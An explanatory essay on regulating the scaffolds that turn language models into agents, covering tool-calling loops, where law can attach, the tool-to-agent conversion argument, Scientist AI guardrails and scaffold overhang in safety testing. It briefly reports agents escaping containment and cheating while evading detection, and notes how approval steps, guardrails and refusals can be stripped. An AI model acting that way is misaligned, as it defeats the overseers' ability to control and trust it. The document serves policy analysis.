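# Regulating the software and settings that turn AI models into agents

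## The parts of an AI agent and the points where law can attach

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions with limited human direction. If a user asks to book a flight to Oslo, a chatbot replies with advice, while an agent searches for flights, picks one and pays for it. Most agents today combine a model, a trained network that turns an input into an output, with a scaffold, the software around the model that feeds it inputs and runs the actions it outputs. Programmers also call the scaffold a "harness" or "wrapper". NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US federal standards agency, similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools".

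Lawmakers who want to limit what agents do have to pick a target, and the parts of an agent often belong to different people or organisations. For example, one company may train the model, another may write the scaffold, and a bank may supply the payment account. The deployer, the person or organisation under whose authority the system runs, switches it on. Whether a rule works depends a good deal on what its target controls.

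### What a model does on a single call

A language model takes in text and produces text. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and "calling" it means running input through those numbers and collecting the output. A call does not send emails, open files or do anything else.

The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial from Educated Guesswork, demonstrates this by telling a model that a shirt is blue, then asking it what colour the shirt is. The model's reply shows no trace of the earlier message. The tutorial fixes this with a few lines of software that resend the whole conversation with every new message. So even an ordinary chatbot is a model plus some software, and the software provides its apparent memory of the conversation.

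If a developer builds a model only to answer requests in this way, or permits only that use, it is a tool model.

### What the scaffold adds

The simplest addition is a set of instructions, which the scaffold places before the user's request to describe the job, the rules and the available tools. Instructions influence the model's output but do not guarantee it. In the tutorial, a small model had access to a tool for turning on the heating. When the request explicitly mentioned the tool, the output included a call to it. When the request was vaguer, the output was a statement that the model had no control over devices, followed by an explanation of how thermostats work.

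A tool call is structured output that names a program and supplies the values to run it with, such as a weather lookup and the word "Paris". OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Function calling*, describes the sequence. The application sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, the application runs the matching code and sends back the result, and the model then returns either a final answer or more tool calls. The guide makes the programmer responsible for running the code: "you must execute it and return the result". Its examples of tools include looking up a customer's account and issuing a refund. Tool descriptions reach the model in a format it was trained on, according to the guide, so some of the skill of writing tool calls is in the model's weights.

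A tool call is only text until a program runs it. Educated Guesswork describes a thermometer tool that had no thermometer behind it and always returned 25 degrees. The model reported 25 degrees as the room's temperature because its only information was the tool's output, which the scaffold passed to it. A real tool call operates an actuator, which is what an agent uses to change the world, such as a payment account, a login, a program that runs code, or a machine.

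The scaffold runs the model in a loop. After running a tool call, it adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model's output contains no further call. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a language model to alternate written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia search, feeding each result back in before the next step. AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, popularized the idea by running OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop on goals that a user typed in.

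Memory, in its basic form, is the growing record of the task that the scaffold resends to the model with each request. For longer jobs, the scaffold can also save notes to files and load them later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says of its memory feature, "Claude requests file operations, and your application executes them." The notes are therefore stored on the computers of whoever runs the scaffold, which matters if an investigator later wants to read them.

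The last parts are permissions and credentials. A permission is a setting that determines which tool calls go through. A credential is the password or key that an outside service requires before it accepts a call. A call can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a scaffold may pass along a command to delete a database, but the database may still reject it because the login is read-only.

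### One task from start to finish

In pseudocode, which is program logic written loosely enough for people to read, the whole arrangement takes about ten lines:

```
history = [instructions, user's task]
repeat, up to 20 times:
    output = model(history, list of tools)
    add output to history
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
    if permissions allow the tool call:
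        result = run the tool call, using stored credentials
    else: result = "not allowed"
    add result to history
```

The model appears in one line, the third. Everything else is ordinary programming of a kind that long predates language models.

Suppose the owner of a small firm types, "Find the unpaid invoice from October and send the customer a reminder." The scaffold has logins for the firm's accounting software and email, and it gives the model three tools, one to search invoices, one to save a draft, and one to send an email.

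| Round | The model decides (output) | The scaffold acts (through an actuator) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tool call to search for unpaid invoices dated October | Logs in to the accounting software, runs the search, and adds the result to the history: invoice 1042, €640, a café |
| 2 | A tool call to save a draft, containing the full text of a polite reminder | Writes the draft to the firm's email account |
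| 3 | A tool call to send that draft to the café's address | Hands the message to the mail server, which delivers it |
| 4 | A sentence reporting that the reminder has gone out, with no tool call | Shows the sentence to the owner and stops |

"Decides" here means only that the model's output determines what happens next. That includes the letter's wording and how stern it is, since the owner specified neither. If there had been two unpaid invoices, the model might have picked one without comment, much as the tutorial's model filled in "living room" when nobody had named a room. If the accounting software wrongly lists a paid invoice as unpaid, the café gets a reminder for a bill it has already paid, even though every part of the agent has worked as designed.

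A lawyer would care most about the third round, because that is when something reaches an outsider. If "send an email" is removed from the list of tools, the task ends with a draft, which the owner can read and send by hand. The model's weights are the same as before, and the letter may be identical. In this case, the agent differs from the drafting assistant by one entry in a list and one login. A scaffold could also keep the tool and add an approval step, where the system stops until a person permits the next action.

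### How small a scaffold can be

The part of the software that makes a model an agent can be small, even though commercial agents are large products. The standard demonstration is mini-SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent from researchers at Princeton and Stanford. PyPI's *Mini SWE Agent*, its page on the public index of Python software, describes the core as "some 100 lines" of code, with a bit more for connecting to a model and starting a run. The agent's only tool is bash, the text command line that programmers can use to edit files and run other programs.

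The "bit more" may be an understatement. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) puts mini-SWE-agent at roughly 9,000 lines of Python. The two figures are compatible if the smaller one counts only the core and the larger one includes the rest of the package. The smaller figure is still the greater concern for a legal definition, because a person can build a working agent with little more than the core. The guide *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch* (Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues) shows how to build one in about 60 lines, with no outside software except what the agent needs to reach a model.

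The usual test of how well such a small agent works is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that, according to SWE-bench, human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. In July 2025 the benchmark's team reported a score of 65% for mini-SWE-agent. By September 2026 the testing company Vals AI had recorded 97% with Claude Opus 5 as the model, at $1.29 and under ten minutes per problem, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. It had also stopped running the test on new models because scores had little room left to rise.

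The scaffold changed somewhat between those dates, and SWE-bench warns that scores from its two main versions are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the rise must come from the models. The weakest model in the same Vals AI table, using the same scaffold, solved 7.8% of the problems. Similarly, the mini-SWE-agent team gave its 2024 agent special tools and interfaces, and found a year later that better models made much of that unnecessary.

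The bigger scaffolds scored lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Claude Code runs cost about a third as much and finished in about a quarter of the time, so the model may have done less work in them. Fixing a bug in an existing program also suits a command line unusually well. An agent that handles a firm's invoices needs connections to accounts and mailboxes, which a 60-line program doesn't include.

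The small loop that Lieret and colleagues print has no permission check. It runs whatever command the model outputs on the user's own computer, and the main limit is that each command times out after 30 seconds. Much of what a commercial scaffold adds is logging, permission settings and approval steps. Someone who strips a scaffold to its minimum may lose little performance on a task like this one, but will probably lose most of the safeguards.

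### Why some people want AI to stay a tool

Some people, including Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would prefer that the most capable models never become agents. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and the essay's website says such systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". He instead wants "Tool AI", powerful systems that remain under human direction and, as he told the podcast network TWiT, "sit there until you ask them to do something". But adding a scaffold may be enough to turn a good tool model into an agent.

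### Where a rule can attach

Two recent attempts to assign responsibility start from who controls what and reach different answers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) argues that whoever receives an output is free to reject it, so whoever acts on it is responsible for the act, and the agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility". This is a theory of causation and does not describe current law in any country. It also relies on the idea that the scaffold "chooses" whether to follow the model's output. In a loop with no permission check, the scaffold makes no such choice, because the programmer made it in advance.

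dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, spreads the duties out. Its comparison is with drunk driving, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and many US states can hold a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. The essay comes from an open supporter of publishing model weights, and it would rarely let a government block a release. But it does allow one exception, for a model that would make catastrophic harm much easier, because publication may then be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. That concession is hard to square with a purely downstream view.

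There are five places where a rule could take hold of an agent.

Law can attach to the **weights** through the model developer, the organisation that trains the model. The developer can be required to test the model, document what it can do, protect the weights from theft, or hold back their release. These requirements work best before the weights are published, because afterwards the developer cannot recall copies or see what people do with them. A regulator could also require websites that host weights for download to state where a model came from, check uploaded files and restrict who may download them. Neither the developer nor the host can control which mailbox someone later connects to the model.

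**Access to the model.** Many developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Each round of the loop then passes through the developer's servers; the invoice task would take four such calls. A regulator can therefore order the developer to identify its customers, keep records, watch for certain patterns of use, or close an account. A ban on the official tool-call format would mostly inconvenience people who obey it, even though OpenAI already offers programmers a setting that makes a model behave as though it had no tools. A scaffold can pick commands out of plain text, and mini-SWE-agent's PyPI page says the program does not need the tool-call feature. The company selling access also sees only text, so it cannot easily tell whether a thermometer reading or a payment is real or simulated.

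Rules for the **scaffold** would apply to integrators, who build products on someone else's model, and to developers of agent frameworks, which are reusable packages for building scaffolds. A law could require both groups to include approval steps, activity logs, spending caps and cautious default settings. Of all the points where law can attach, this is the closest to the behaviour that people worry about. A company with customers and an office will probably comply, but it is much harder to enforce the law against someone who writes a 60-line scaffold at home. Any user of a published framework such as OpenClaw can also delete the approval step.

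**The actuators.** Banks, email services, cloud-computing firms and makers of machines all decide which instructions to accept. A government could require them to verify who is behind an account, cap the value of automatic payments, have a person confirm payments above some amount, or keep actions reversible for a while. NIST asked for evidence on this approach, including how to constrain the places where an agent acts and how to undo what it has done. Such rules apply whatever model or scaffold the agent uses, including home-made ones. But a bank often cannot tell whether a person or a program is using a login, so checks aimed at agents then burden everybody. The rules also don't reach actuators that have no gatekeeper, such as a command line on the user's own computer.

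**The deployer.** The owner of the small firm cannot retrain the model and probably cannot read the scaffold's code, but does choose whether to give the agent the email password, whether to check drafts before they go out, and whether to leave it running overnight. A law can require deployers to grant only the access a task needs, supervise the agent, keep records, and pay for any damage. Liability works only if a court can find the deployer and the deployer has the money to pay. It also comes after the harm, which is tolerable for a wrongly sent reminder but much less so for the catastrophes Aguirre has in mind.

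One company can occupy several of these positions. Anthropic trains Claude, sells access to it and writes Claude Code, so a single order to Anthropic could cover the weights, the access and the scaffold. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the same duties may be split among that developer, a hosting site in another country, and a deployer unknown to both.

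## Why restricting the model alone may not prevent agents

A law could try to prevent dangerous agents by allowing only tool models, which answer requests and do nothing else. The obvious worry is that someone will put such a model in a loop. Written out as steps, the worry becomes what can be called the conversion argument:

1. If a model gives good answers to the question "What should be done next?", someone can use those answers to choose actions.
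2. Software that asks this question repeatedly and carries out the answers is cheap and ordinary.
3. So a rule that the model satisfies on its own does not stop the whole system from being an agent.

A regulator who finds a model harmless on its own has learned only part of what matters about an agent that contains it. Rules for models may still be worth having, and agents built this way may perform poorly.

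### Where the argument comes from

Much of the debate goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the option of building AI as a tool. The relevant part of the critique, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another, and there is no reason for the software to be deceptive.

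Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then summarises the result for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that because almost all software keeps the calculation separate from the second step, programmers could simply write the version that summarises.

This is a good argument that tools are possible, but it also shows how easily they could be turned into agents. Karnofsky's pseudocode for a tool predicts the outcome of each possible action, keeps the one with the highest score, and ends with an instruction to report it. Replacing "report" with "execute" would make the program an agent. Karnofsky expected that some people might launch agents to gain power, and wanted security measures to stop them. He also suggested letting a tool skip some human reviews of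 its data collection once they had proved unnecessary, which would turn it into an agent more gradually.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that a planning tool and an agent would be much alike internally, because both must predict the world and search for good plans. He also doubted that software naturally waits for permission, since computers rearrange their memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without it. Human review is not always useful either, because the full reason for a chess computer's move may be a search through billions of positions, which nobody can check. Most of this reply concerns whether a tool would itself be safe, but the conversion argument applies even to a model that is harmless until someone connects it to something.

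Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives reasons why people would turn a tool into an agent. People who ask for driving directions mostly want to be at their destination, and would skip the driving if they could. Human review also limits speed. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. Branwen's best example is chess played by teams of humans and computers. At first the humans chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

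Chess is a favourable example for Branwen because it has clear rules and a lost game hurts nobody. By contrast, a small firm that lets an agent send payment reminders unchecked saves a few minutes but may lose a customer. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. The essay also makes the bolder claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools, since an agent can choose which data to examine and can match any tool by not acting. The second reason assumes the agent has learned when not to act, as Branwen acknowledges.

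K. Eric Drexler was more hopeful about doing without general-purpose agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he presented advanced AI as a collection of services. Lee (2021) explains in a student paper, *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, that each service does a specific task with limited time and resources. Drexler counts agents as one "class of service-providing products" (quoted in Pablo, 2022, on the Effective Altruism Forum). If he is right, an economy could get most of what it wants from AI without building agents that pursue open-ended goals, which counts against the view that such agents are inevitable. But someone who wants an agent to make money can still assemble one from the services on offer.

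### Can a question-answering model choose actions?

A model might answer single questions well and still fail at long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failed step ruins the whole task. A task of 100 steps then succeeds about 37% of the time, and a task of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. But if the success rate per step rises to 99.9%, the 500-step task succeeds about 61% of the time, so a small improvement in the model can make a nearly useless agent useful. Real agents can also recover from some errors, for example by correcting a failed program and running it again.

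This objection is therefore reassuring only about weak models. The Vals AI coding tests showed that a strong model can do much more than a weak one in the same small scaffold. Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to evade detection. Those agents were able to keep working toward a goal.

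A developer could instead train the model to refuse requests to act, but a request for action can look exactly like a request for advice. For example, a scaffold can send the model the question "What would a good bookkeeper do next about this unpaid invoice?" and then carry out the answer. Refusals work better when the requested content is itself harmful, such as a computer virus, because it then hardly matters whether a person or a scaffold runs it. Someone with a copy of the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

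A limit on the number of calls to a model would hamper an agent that makes hundreds of them, but sending the invoice reminder to the café takes only four. Somebody also has to enforce the limit. A company that sells access to a model can count calls, but nobody counts them when a user runs downloaded weights.

Restricting the form of the output is more promising. Suppose a model cannot write plans or tool calls and returns only probabilities. A scaffold can still list some possible actions, ask how likely each one is to achieve the goal, and choose the highest:

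```
next action = the action a with the highest
              P(goal is achieved | situation so far, do a)
```

If the goal is to get the café to pay within two weeks, the model might return a 40% chance of payment for an email, 55% for a phone call and 20% for doing nothing. The scaffold arranges the call, adds the outcome to its description of the situation, and queries the model again.

The restriction makes the agent harder to build, because something other than the restricted model has to suggest the actions and planning ahead takes many more queries. With ten options at each step, a scaffold that picks one step at a time needs 200 queries for a 20-step task, while comparing every possible 20-step plan would take 10<sup>20</sup>. A second, weaker language model could ease both problems by suggesting a few sensible options.

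### Scientist AI

Bengio has proposed a model of roughly this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build an alternative to today's leading models.

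The design has two main components. One generates possible explanations for what it observes, and the other uses those explanations to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system treats "somebody wrote that X" as different from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. It keeps no memory between questions.

Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, the ability to act (which they call "affordances"), and goal-directedness. They think an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them, and their design removes the goals and most of the ability to act. But a scaffold can restore both by writing a goal into each question and connecting the answers to actuators. It can also supply the memory that the model lacks. The researchers acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some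 goal, have outside software carry out the answers, and feed the results back to the model. They add that somebody could do this inadvertently.

Their technical remedy is a guardrail, a second copy of Scientist AI that estimates how likely an answer is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. They do not think this is enough, and also call for legislation, regulation and international treaties.

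A follow-up paper makes the limits of the proposal clearer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

```
P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R
```

A predictor counts as dangerous here if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training begins, in any group with similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The researchers expect R to be small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. But they cannot compute either number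 directly in practice, so the theorem mostly identifies what would have to be true for the predictor to be safe.

Even a perfect result from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would cover only the predictor. Their argument excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds, and they write that their guarantees "do not preclude" using the predictor in an agent. They want any agency to come from scaffold code that people can inspect, with the guardrail controlling what the system outputs.

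The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it doesn't. If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, for instance, the odds rise about tenfold, and a guardrail on a cautious setting would withhold the answer. The guardrail is harder to apply to an agent because, as the researchers acknowledge, many steps that each look acceptable could add up to something harmful. Whoever controls the scaffold can also delete the guardrail. So even under this proposal, which focuses more than most on making the model itself safe, a regulator would need to know what software surrounds the model.

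### Is the scaffold really cheap?

Lieret and colleagues wrote an agent in 60 lines of code, which shows that the loop is easy to write. Banning it would also be awkward, because ordinary chatbots depend on similar software.

A better objection is that turning a loop into a useful product is expensive, but the expense mainly deters hobbyists, who may be happy with a command line on their own computer anyway. A firm that wants an agent to buy its supplies needs reliable connections to sellers, an account with money in it, and someone to call when an order goes wrong, and these can cost far more than the loop. A company that expects to profit from the agent can pay for them, and a rule addressed only to model developers gives it no reason not to.

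### Four hard cases

A narrow program such as AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. It cannot generate a plan for handling an unpaid invoice, and no scaffold will change that. A laboratory could put it in a loop with a program that varies the sequence and a robot that makes the most promising versions. The result might be an agent, but it would work only on proteins, and the program that varies the sequence would choose the steps. Bengio and colleagues (2025) think people might operate narrow agents safely if the agents' limits make loss of control unlikely enough.

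The conversion argument mostly fails for the protein predictor, because the predictor cannot answer the general question the argument starts from. But a general-purpose model can use the predictor as one of its tools. Rules for the predictor wouldn't cover that larger agent, even though the agent's work depends on the predictor.

**A chatbot whose user carries out every step.** Suppose a user wants to set up an online shop with a chatbot that has no tools. The user follows each of the chatbot's instructions and pastes the result back into the chat, doing the scaffold's work by hand. At 30 seconds per step, a 200-step job involves 100 minutes of copying. Branwen makes a similar point about navigation apps, saying that drivers who use them become "appendages" of the software.

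This chatbot is hardly an agent, since the user can notice something odd and stop at any step. But a rule that barred the model from this use would also bar ordinary step-by-step advice. If the user later writes a script to do the copying, the system becomes an agent even though the model hasn't changed.

A user asks a model for a program that emails 10,000 customers, and software runs the program as soon as the model has written it. If the model responds only once and never sees what happens next, this is closer to ordinary automation than to an agent, because the program fixes the steps in advance. If the software sends error messages back to the model and runs each corrected version, the model is now choosing actions in response to results.

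A law that covered only agents might therefore miss the first arrangement, even though a mistake there could annoy just as many customers. A cap on model calls would also do little to restrict that arrangement. Banning models from writing code would stop both arrangements, but it would remove one of the models' most useful abilities, so it makes more sense to control where the code runs and which accounts it can use.

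A planner whose user only presses Enter meets Karnofsky's description of a tool, because it displays a plan and waits. A commenter on the 2012 critique imagined such a program offering "press Enter for achieving peace", with no people left two years later. *Tools versus agents* gives a similar example, an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and returns two plans, one to cure all diseases and one to kill everybody.

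Users will reject the second plan if they read it, but they may press Enter out of habit, and the model cannot guarantee that they read anything first. The keypress is also easy to automate, since Unix-like systems have long included a program called `yes` that can supply endless confirmations. Whether an unread approval should count in law is a separate question, but in practice this planner can act as an agent, only slightly slower.

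### What rules for models can still do

Intelligence is the hardest of the three ingredients of agency for a scaffold to supply. Better scaffolds can raise a model's test scores, but they don't enable a protein-prediction model to do bookkeeping. A rule that keeps a model narrow, or keeps a very capable model's weights private, therefore limits the agents people can build from it. A model's intelligence is a stronger basis for regulation than whether the model acts on its own.

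Rules for models can also address misbehaviour that starts in training. Bengio suggests that training models to imitate human writing and rewarding them for pleasing human raters encourages behaviour nobody asked for, and that developers need to rethink how they train the most advanced models. (Many of those models are also trained to use tools, which further blurs the line between tool and agent.) If Bengio is right, an approval step in the scaffold may catch some bad actions but won't remove their cause.

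A safer model can also be useful inside an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one of several layers of protection. In its example, an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and Scientist AI predicts what the patch might do. The paper still calls for independent verification and operational controls around Scientist AI.

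## Whether safety assessments must assume better scaffolds

Before releasing a powerful model, developers usually test whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network. The result depends partly on the scaffold they use. If a model fails with a crude scaffold, somebody else may get the same model to succeed a month later with a better one.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. They may rewrite its instructions, give it tools, build it a scaffold or let it run longer. Scaffold overhang is the gap between what a model does with the scaffolds used to test it and what it could do with better ones.

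Overhang does not include gains from new training. If a developer gives a model more training in using a web browser and its score rises, the weights have changed, so it is no longer the model the testers assessed. But people often change the weights and the scaffold together, and some of the best-known figures combine the gains from both.

### Converting a better scaffold into training compute

Five extra points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than five extra points on a coding test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More training compute tends to make a model more capable.

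To calculate the gain, researchers take a model trained with C operations and measure its score without the scaffold, then with it. They estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach the second score without the scaffold. Then they divide:

```
compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C
```

The main estimate of how much scaffolds improve performance comes from LATS, a program that has a model try several courses of action, test its code, and continue from the most promising attempt. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

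The study's example of tool use was Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and a few other aids. It beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on questions about facts, maths and dates. It showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The gain was therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by between 1 (no gain) and more than 20, depending on the task. Toolformer's developers trained it to use the tools, with about 0.1% of the compute used for its original training, so the gain is not purely an effect of the scaffold.

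These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. They also gave no figure for many scaffolds. One of these ran chemistry experiments through a robot, and no amount of extra training would let a model operate a robot it isn't connected to.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

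Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a new scaffold gives it a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some task:

```
4 × 10^24 × 5 = 2 × 10^25
```

On that task, the model now performs like one trained with twice the threshold amount of compute. Its compute counted under the law is still 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, because the threshold covers training and the scaffold is added afterwards. Even if the developer also trained the model to use tools, and this added 0.1% to its training compute as it did for Toolformer, the total would rise only to 4.004 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

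Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to allow for a fivefold gain from scaffolding. But the gain depends on the task and the scaffold, and the same model may gain nothing on another task. A lower threshold would also cover many models that no scaffold has made dangerous.

The Act has a more flexible route, which lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that choice. This route suits the example better, but the Commission first has to notice the scaffold's effect.

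### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

More recent experiments compare scaffolds directly. One of the largest is the Princeton-hosted *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which covers 21,730 attempts at tasks with nine models and nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, it compares a scaffold built for the benchmark with a general-purpose one, model by model. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent reruns the code behind a scientific paper and answers questions about the results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of the SWE-bench coding test.

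The leaderboard's team soon found that their specialised scaffold could also limit a model's performance. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The Claude Code score later rose to 95% because the team corrected grading errors and dropped an impossible task. The older Opus 4.1, however, scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

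*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a corrected set of 39 tasks. The gap for Opus 4.5 was only about 8 points, so flaws in the original test may have exaggerated the earlier gap. For GPT-5.4 the gap was 44 points. The researchers found in the logs that GPT-5.4 got its answer by looking at an image of a graph in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in OpenAI's Codex. Agents often did this after failing to run the paper's code, and the answers they got this way were wrong about half the time.

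Results on SWE-bench vary just as much. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found a gap of 20 points between scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and less than one point between two scaffolds for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Test | Lowest-scoring scaffold | Highest-scoring scaffold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | CORE-Bench v1.1 | CORE-Agent, 51% | Codex, 95% (97% in some settings) | Nadgir and colleagues |
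| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Bench v1.1 | OpenCode, 82% | CORE-Agent, 100% | Nadgir and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | SWE-agent, 33.6% | PatchPilot, 53.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench | mini-SWE-agent, 76.8% | OpenHands, 77.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6, so testers can't pick one best scaffold and use it for every model.

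Some of the difference in scores between scaffolds is noise. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses public SWE-bench entries and finds that the typical model's score varied by 15.6 points across scaffolds. When developers resubmitted the same model and scaffold later, the typical difference was 5.4 points. The entries are not a controlled experiment, since each developer chose what to submit. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives similar figures for SWE-bench Verified, where changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

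The clearest null result is from METR, a non-profit that measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these commercial products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in a scaffold that proposes several actions and rates them before choosing one.

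Neither product was significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as much text to work with barely changed its result. But companies design these products for people who check on the work, and METR's tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex still sometimes finished by offering further help.

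*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and reading files. The results did not support Starace's prediction, written before the tests, that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. Such a pattern would have been convenient for regulators. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, more than for Anthropic's smaller models, but only 6 points for GPT-5.5.

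The figure for Opus excludes attempts that a software fault cut short, and it falls to 14 points if those count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the loop. This limitation hardly matters to a safety assessor, who has to consider both effects.

### How much room is left?

Most of these experiments compare existing scaffolds, so they show how badly a tester can underestimate a model by choosing a poor one. They are much less useful for estimating the overhang that remains after a tester has tried several good scaffolds, because that depends on how much the best future scaffold will outperform the best current one, which is unknown.

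The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked intensively for two weeks to improve on its own best scaffold. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this raised one model's success on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also matched an unoptimised scaffold's 25% success rate using only about 13% as many tokens, the chunks of text that models process. A serious criminal group could easily put in the same two weeks of work.

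AISI also compared the best outside scaffolds with a simple loop on SWE-bench. The scaffolds' advantage peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and has since narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

Scaffolds don't always improve with new releases. *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold on 50 problems, using the same model throughout. The success rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant upward trend. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Princeton leaderboard's data and warned that it could not show how much further scaffolds would improve.

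Scaffolds with similar success rates can also differ greatly in cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that in some cases a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about one-hundredth of the cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that scaffolds running the same model differed by at most 8 points in success rate, but by up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task. An attacker who can afford 40 times as many attempts is more dangerous, even if each attempt is no more likely to work.

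A test that stops a model early can miss a dangerous ability even when the scaffold is otherwise excellent, because some models do better with more rounds or tokens. The ten-line loop that sent the café its invoice reminder stops after 20 rounds, but anyone can change that number. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks for the first time after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

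### What assessors must do now

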